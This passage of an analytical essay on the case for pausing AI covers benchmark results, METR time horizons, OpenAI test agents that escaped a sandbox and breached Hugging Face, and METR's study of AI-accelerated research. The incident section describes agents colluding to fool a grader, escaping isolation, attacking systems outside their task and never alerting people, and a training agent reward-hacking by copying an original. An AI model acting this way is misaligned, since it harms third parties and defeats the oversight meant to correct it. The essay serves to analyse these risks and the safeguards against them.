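OpenAI found a different fault in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see past moves and its own short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old material when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public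 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unsound because OpenAI tested its model on the easier public games, while Opus 5 played the hidden ones. But OpenAI was right about the memory problem, and Chollet more or less agreed, saying that settings were acceptable if any customer could use them and nobody had developed them for the benchmark.

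ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the hidden games, according to how much reasoning the testers allowed:

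| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra barely needed its reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort and good memory than with maximum effort and poor memory. On the Standard harness, it did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that cannot reason in private writes more of its plan into the notes, which it keeps.

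TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. But the 99.9% is at least as relevant to what a current system can do, because companies sell models with the memory features switched on.

### What ARC Prize concludes

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a frontier model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems that solved the games to still need far more exploration than people. Astra also wrote itself notes in a private shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and used them to track objects and plan ahead.

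Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in a statement on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that. The games have tight limits and fixed goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect, conditions that are rare outside computer games.

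Astra was also expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game plus $5 for each one they solved. Chollet's definition concerns knowledge and practice rather than money, so by that definition the cost does not make Astra less efficient. But it shows how much the benchmark leaves out by not counting the computation used for reasoning.

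Researchers still disagree about what the earlier models lacked. The foundation argued in March that reading the grid was not the obstacle, because the same models could win some games with a good harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that the scores depend on perception rather than planning. People see a picture, whereas the model in OpenAI's tests received each frame as text. If the paper is right, some of the rise in scores since March comes from models reading grids better, which is useful but not quite what Chollet set out to measure.

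Newer models have appeared since September, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first on a general index of AI models in late October, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. ARC-AGI-3 scores with the adapter can now barely distinguish such models from Astra, but scores on the Standard harness still have room to rise.

Together, these results are good evidence that Astra can learn small, rule-governed games about as efficiently as people can. It is uncertain how far this extends to other kinds of learning, and the *Witness* results give some reason for caution.

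### How long a task a model can finish

The games in ARC-AGI-3 take a person minutes, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model can complete long tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". It gives skilled people a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks towards certain failure on the longest. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

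One way to write the curve uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*k*

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a good example, though its figures are out of date. On METR's original suite of tasks, it had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, so (289 ÷ 27)^*k* = 4, which gives *k* ≈ 0.585. For a 16-hour task, or 960 minutes, the odds are (289 ÷ 960)^0.585 ≈ 0.50. If the curve holds for tasks that long, a model with a 50% horizon of under five hours would complete about 33% of 16-hour tasks.

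An employer who needs reliable work should look at the 27 minutes, but an attacker who can tolerate many failures might be satisfied with one success in three. If each attempt were independent, three attempts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. The curve alone cannot establish that independence. The model may instead nearly always succeed on a third of such tasks and nearly always fail on the others, so retrying would achieve little.

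METR has since enlarged its task suite. In January 2026 it estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, and in March a correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. So the Mythos figure is a lower bound, and the real horizon might be 17 hours or several times that.

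These results are evidence of intelligence in the sense of completing long tasks unaided, for software tasks of up to about two working days. They are also averages over tasks with a clear goal and a definite way to check the answer, and much of an ordinary job has neither.

### What happens outside the tests

There is only patchy evidence that AI's high test scores translate into people getting far more done. In the trial most directly relevant to the danger from chatbots, reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or to use the internet without them. The novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. The primary endpoint was the share who completed the core of the whole sequence, which was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without.

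That is about four people against five, so the trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. The trial is decent evidence that access to mid-2025 models, which scored well on biology questions, did not make beginners competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show whether access to models from late 2026 would, or how much those models could help a trained biologist.

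Software developers produce more with AI, but less of that work reaches users than one might expect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it, and if those steps don't speed up, faster coding mostly creates a backlog. The model's success at long coding tasks may therefore be real and still have a modest effect on the economy.

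Neither study gives much reason to worry less about cyberattacks, because an agent can break into a server without manual dexterity or skill at persuading customers.

### Whether human-level intelligence has arrived

*A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that can match the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws on the psychology of human intelligence to score ten abilities, such as general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

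Those scores describe models that are now well behind the frontier. The total can also mislead, because a person who did well on nine abilities but could form no new memories would score 90% and be unable to hold most jobs. Memory is therefore the ability most worth retesting in newer models. The adapter results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that software around a model can partly compensate for weak memory, at least for the length of a game. Whether that counts as the model's own ability is partly a matter of definition, but it should count when judging what a deployed system can do.

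Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, disputed in September 2026 that Astra is AGI. He has long argued that language models do well near their training data and fail unpredictably away from it. ARC-AGI-3 makes this argument harder to maintain, since its hidden games were designed to be far from any training data. The *Witness* game in which Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor is the kind of evidence that would support him, but it is a single game.

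Yann LeCun pointed out in 2023 that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and he still says that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks that a system needs to learn how the physical world behaves, and that text is a poor way to learn it. Astra's shorthand notes are some evidence against the broad claim that language models can't learn how a world works, because the notes amount to a working model of a small world that Astra had not seen before. They are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim about the physical world, because the game is a grid of 4,096 cells that, unlike traffic, doesn't change until the player moves.

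The best argument on the other side is that sceptics apply a double standard. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, made this argument in *Nature* in February 2026, several months before Astra. A person doesn't have to be perfect, master every field or learn like everybody else to be called intelligent. People infer general intelligence in one another from what they can do across many subjects, and the four argue that current models already qualify on that evidence. They are right that sceptics sometimes demand things no human could do.

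But this argument is weaker for the other two senses of intelligence than for broad exam-like performance, where hardly anyone now disputes that the models do well. Someone who is good at chemistry, law and translation can normally also learn a new job in a few months and remember it the next year, so with people it is safe to infer one ability from the other. That inference is less safe with models, since GPT-5.5 came close to the top in most exams but scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3.

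The dispute matters less to premise 1 than its prominence suggests. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, even though the company's best score on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 was still 7.8% at the time.

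## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, without being told to, got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Over the next two months, OpenAI paused parts of its work several times. The attack is unusually direct evidence for premise 1 of the case for a pause, that current systems have dangerous abilities that existing safeguards do not match. OpenAI's pauses are a small test of premise 3, that developers would use the time gained to reduce the harm.

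### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking software. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, any other method counted as a failure. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

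Many of the exercises are unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the makers of ExploitGym that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the intended weakness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved (0.93 ÷ 198 against 0.07 ÷ 700).

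OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

### From a message board to a break-in

The agents did share one service, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran so they could install programs. On 8 July an agent with an impossible exercise found it could leave notes there and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

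The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automatic grader would check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they organised large projects to fool it. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own chances. An agent with plenty of working time left hesitated before agreeing to one of these experiments, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

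On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet, and posted them on the board. The next day agents found weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, and hundreds dropped their other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, according to METR. OpenAI calculated that the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

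Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on the 13th.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were trying to steal the answers, according to their timeline, which is quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR had access to the agents' chains of thought and reached a slightly different conclusion, that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. Understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or attempts for about 30%, but an AI classifier assigned these labels and METR had no time to check them closely.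 These motives are the reasons the agents wrote down, which may not fully explain their behaviour.

None of this was necessary to pass, because OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

The agents' chains of thought, which METR published in late August, make it hard to believe Fortune's (2026) report a month earlier that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether the attack was ethical. One decided, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, calling this social engineering, although it had itself found the credentials that started the attack. Only three to six agents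 considered alerting a person, and none did.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed with the company on seven questions to answer, and OpenAI could redact confidential details from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators. METR's counts are therefore approximate. The main events are better established, because Hugging Face separately reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, partly from its own logs.

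### How it came to light, and what it damaged

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of language models that sort through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of unknown origin and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. When staff gave the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters, which had not stopped the attack, blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that they could run on their own machines.

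OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's research network led its security team to the agents. The team found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but it had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

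OpenAI admitted in its technical report that it had missed several earlier warnings and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents first left notes for one another on 12 May, during training, and an internal team saw some of this later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the holes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

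The damage was modest compared with the access the agents had. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for many internal services. They opened five customers' datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it publishes, but it had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. The agents also took over a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

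Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier on Security asks why US authorities are not prosecuting the company anyway, and compares the attack with the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. It also suggests that people would have called the attack an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out.

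### Dangerous agents or badly run tests

Many people took the attack as proof that AI agents are already dangerous, whether or not they are generally intelligent. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". On this view, the failure was in the agents themselves, which could find previously unknown weaknesses, recognised that the attack was out of bounds, and carried it out anyway.

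OpenAI's study of the research model's training supports this. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Over the training run, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication both became more common. If rewarding results produces this behaviour, other models trained the same way will probably show it too.

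Similar behaviour has been reported elsewhere. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package published by one of the models had run on 15 systems. METR also mentions improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

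Amodei's forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within a year goes well beyond any of these cases. The July attack makes the mechanism credible, but it doesn't show how much damage to expect or when. Both depend on how fast capabilities grow, whether alignment improves along with them, and how well defenders use the same tools. In July, Hugging Face detected the swarm and shut it out within days.

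The other interpretation is that OpenAI ran its tests badly. It gave persistent agents impossible tasks, connected them all to one shared service, turned safeguards off and ignored its alarms. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes this case from the point of view of security staff. Its lessons are to isolate whatever runs untrusted code and to watch the credentials that turn a small intrusion into a large one. Both long predate AI agents, and SANS considers only the attacker's speed and autonomy new.

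According to OpenAI, its chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it repeated the exercises with the instructions and software that its customers' models run with.

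This explains convincingly how OpenAI could have prevented the July attack, but it gives less reason to expect that ordinary security will be enough next time. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, or isolated environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. It then repaired the flaws it found in early July, and the agents escaped again almost immediately. The hundredfold reduction is a preliminary result from the company with most to gain from it. If it carried over directly, it would reduce 700 attackers to about seven. That would be far better, but seven might still do damage, since a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials.

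Better isolation at AI companies also does not stop people from running such agents on purpose. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones with public weights, to reach comparable ability soon. Criminals who use these models will not instruct them to stay within bounds.

### What evidence would separate the two

The most useful experiment would run current agents in a sealed copy of the July environment, with impossible tasks, normal safeguards and an explicit option to give up. If they nearly always gave up, the problem would look like bad testing. If they kept attacking systems outside the task, training would have created the problem, and better sandboxes would only contain it.

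The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has done part of this. In September TNW reported its results from a fully simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This favours the first interpretation, since the test involved no real-world configuration mistake and the newer model completed attacks more often. But because the institute counted completed attacks, the increase may come partly from greater skill, not just greater readiness to attack. Counting attempts too and repeating the runs with the safeguards on would help separate the two.

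Investigators could also look for the cause in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to answer questions after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably fix it. METR's own investigation of the July attack did not cover these questions. It also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters a great deal for Amodei's forecast.

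The remaining test is whether incidents continue after a company has tightened its security. OpenAI's experience in September is some evidence on this.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first stopped work on the model responsible for the attack. By 23 July it had shut down workloads using this family of research models, and on 25 July it ended all training and inference on the main model and its derivatives. It restricted access to the weights so tightly that in August neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could use the model.

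The pause announced on 18 August was broader but short. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and alignment and had them test its own research systems for weaknesses by attacking them. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August, while the company used smaller runs to check its safeguards and collect evidence about how the models behaved. OpenAI says the work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. The delay to its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was short, and the company began releasing the model on 3 September.

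The pauses led to specific changes at OpenAI. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it evaluates a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or trains one with tools. If a monitor raises a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would presumably have stopped the run after the 27 June alarm, because staff had traced that alarm to a real problem. OpenAI also built training exercises that reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and others that teach it to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over it.

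These are sensible responses to the causes OpenAI identified, and they support premise 3, but they did not prevent another escape. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Work on less capable models could continue. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

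This pause had no end date. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the company decides when that condition is met. The September escape was much less harmful than the one in July, and OpenAI dealt with it far sooner, so the new controls may well have helped. Even so, the September escape is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of security work can solve the problem.

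Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, which is roughly what went wrong in July. OpenAI gave up, or at least postponed, income from a new product. But withholding a finished model does not slow development, and the July attack came from a model that was not intended for release.

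### Safety cases before training

OpenAI also proposes that developers complete a safety case before they start a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write them for regulators. AI companies have mostly done their safety checks at the point of release.

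Moving the check to the start of training makes sense after the July attack. The research model was for internal use only, so a pre-release check would not have applied to it. Its agents had also begun leaving one another notes during training, two months before the attack.

A safety case for the July tests would have had to support at least three claims: that the agents could not leave the sandbox, that someone would notice and stop them if they did, and that they were unlikely to try. OpenAI would probably have defended the first in good faith, because it had tested the sandbox and did not know about the flaws. The second was false, which an outside reviewer could have discovered by asking whether the monitors were running and who had the authority to stop a run. As for the third, OpenAI had not yet measured how often its agents attacked systems outside their task.

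The third claim is also the hardest to support before training, because the model does not yet exist. A developer has to argue from smaller models or earlier versions of the model, as OpenAI did in August before it restarted its largest run. This evidence is weakest when the new model can do something its predecessors could not, which is when the safety case matters most. A developer could reduce this problem by updating the safety case periodically during the run and stopping if the evidence no longer supported the case.

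Someone also has to judge whether a safety case is good enough. The limits on AI capabilities that OpenAI proposed in November also leave open who would make that kind of judgment, and the outside auditors in September's White House Accord have no legal force behind them. If OpenAI had assessed its own safety case in early July, the reviewers would have relied on its managers' understanding of the June alarm, but the managers responsible for the response did not yet know that the message board existed.

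## Anthropic's delay and the claim that AI is speeding up AI research

In late 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November until January at the earliest. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. But the main argument for slowing AI development is now recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks current models cannot do this without human involvement but may be able to soon. If he is right, premise 1 of the case for a pause is stronger for the next systems than for today's. The delay is also another small test of premise 3, about how developers would use the time gained.

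### Why the rate of progress became the worry

The 2023 open letter objected to AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Many people in the industry now worry at least as much about how fast AI is improving. In his September essay, Amodei gave recursive self-improvement as his first reason for slowing down and the Hugging Face attack as his second. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

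The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had the same fear. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. *Pacing the Frontier* says society might need "the option to buy time", but it does not call for an immediate slowdown. It adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government gets involved.

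Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* why speed is dangerous. If AI does more of the research, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of it. Each round leaves people less time to check a model before it helps build the next. Acceleration also makes waiting for conclusive evidence risky, since there may be little time left to act on it.

### When the loop takes off and when it fades

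AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. Suppose progress comes in rounds, each an improvement of the same size. Every new model makes research faster, but the next round also takes more work, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Then:

time for next round = time for this round × (growth in work needed ÷ growth in research speed)

If the first round takes 12 months, each new model makes research 50% faster, and each round needs 20% more work than the last, then the second round takes 12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 9.6 months. The third takes 7.7 months, the fourth 6.1, and the tenth about seven weeks. By this formula, infinitely many rounds fit into five years, so something outside it, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop the process.

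If the two percentages are swapped, so that each model makes research 20% faster but each round needs 50% more work, the rounds lengthen from 12 months to 15, 18.75 and 23.4. By the fourth round, research still runs 1.7 times as fast as at the start, and without AI's help that round would have taken more than 40 months. So a company can truthfully report that AI has sped up its research even when the feedback loop is too weak to keep progress from slowing.

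Tom Cunningham and colleagues judged in 2026 that the feedback loops created by AI speeding up AI research were "not currently strong enough" to keep progress accelerating by themselves. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill explained the economics for METR in July, shortly before METR's staff began an investigation inside Anthropic.

Steps that AI can't speed up also weaken the loop. If a project is half coding and half waiting for experiments to finish, and AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12)).

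### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work largely from start to finish while people supervise. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution. The index could also overstate Claude's contribution to progress if people hand over the routine parts first.

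OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI measured this itself too. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI hopes to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

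Kirgis and colleagues ran a more independent check in July. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases with models from mid-2026 cannot settle much, but they suggest that agents are already good at carrying out experiments but not yet at judging what the experiments establish.

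In a September essay, the writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was. On his reading, OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on real research tasks from the company's own work, where one would expect a strong feedback loop to show up. His objection was fair given the public evidence at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz is far more alarmed than Naam, but he grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress.

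### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

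METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

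METR's figure of 1.9 depends on how it is calculated. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic may have been partly catching up with its rivals, or it may have tuned its models to the benchmarks less than they had. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, using a different method that Rodriguez describes. Ord's estimate allows for the one-off jump that usually comes with a much bigger training run, like the one that produced Mythos. Todd had raised both possibilities in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when he doubted that a feedback loop was behind the jump.

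Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR rightly treats this as very weak evidence, since a person can code 12 times faster without the company's models improving nearly 12 times faster.

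METR says the evidence it could not publish made it take the doubling more seriously. Readers have to trust it on this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reason is sensible, but it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect.

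So AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, and a doubling is plausible. It is much less clear whether the loop can sustain itself. METR measured the current speed of research, but the loop takes off only if each round keeps getting shorter. The investigators saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but their view changed several times as they learned more, and they are not confident in it. They also found that people, assisted by AI, still drive most of the progress.

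### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research, which is met when AI helps the company make two years of progress in one. Anthropic had denied reaching it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its case on automated research inadequate, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and coarse to show much. In August, Anthropic stated that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

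Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before it told investors this, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the first is about the company and the second is about one model.

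According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had planned that by this point it would have security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers and would monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. It was still strengthening its security when it announced that it had reached this point.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026, defining AGI as an AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047.

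A September paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than a dozen other researchers is about a narrower milestone. According to Exame, some of its extrapolations, which the researchers call tentative, suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Rodriguez reports that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, sees about a one-in-three chance that companies build superintelligence within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, says METR's report shifted his forecast towards superintelligence in one to two years.

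Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, because a system could automate most AI research without beating good professionals at every other desk job. Some comes from timing, since the institute's survey predates METR's findings by about six months. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That makes 2050 look too late but gives little support for 2027. A straight line through Anthropic's figures for February and August reaches 100% in early 2028, and there is no good reason to think the last tasks will be as easy to hand over as the first.

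### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the essay's key paragraph, which gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January.

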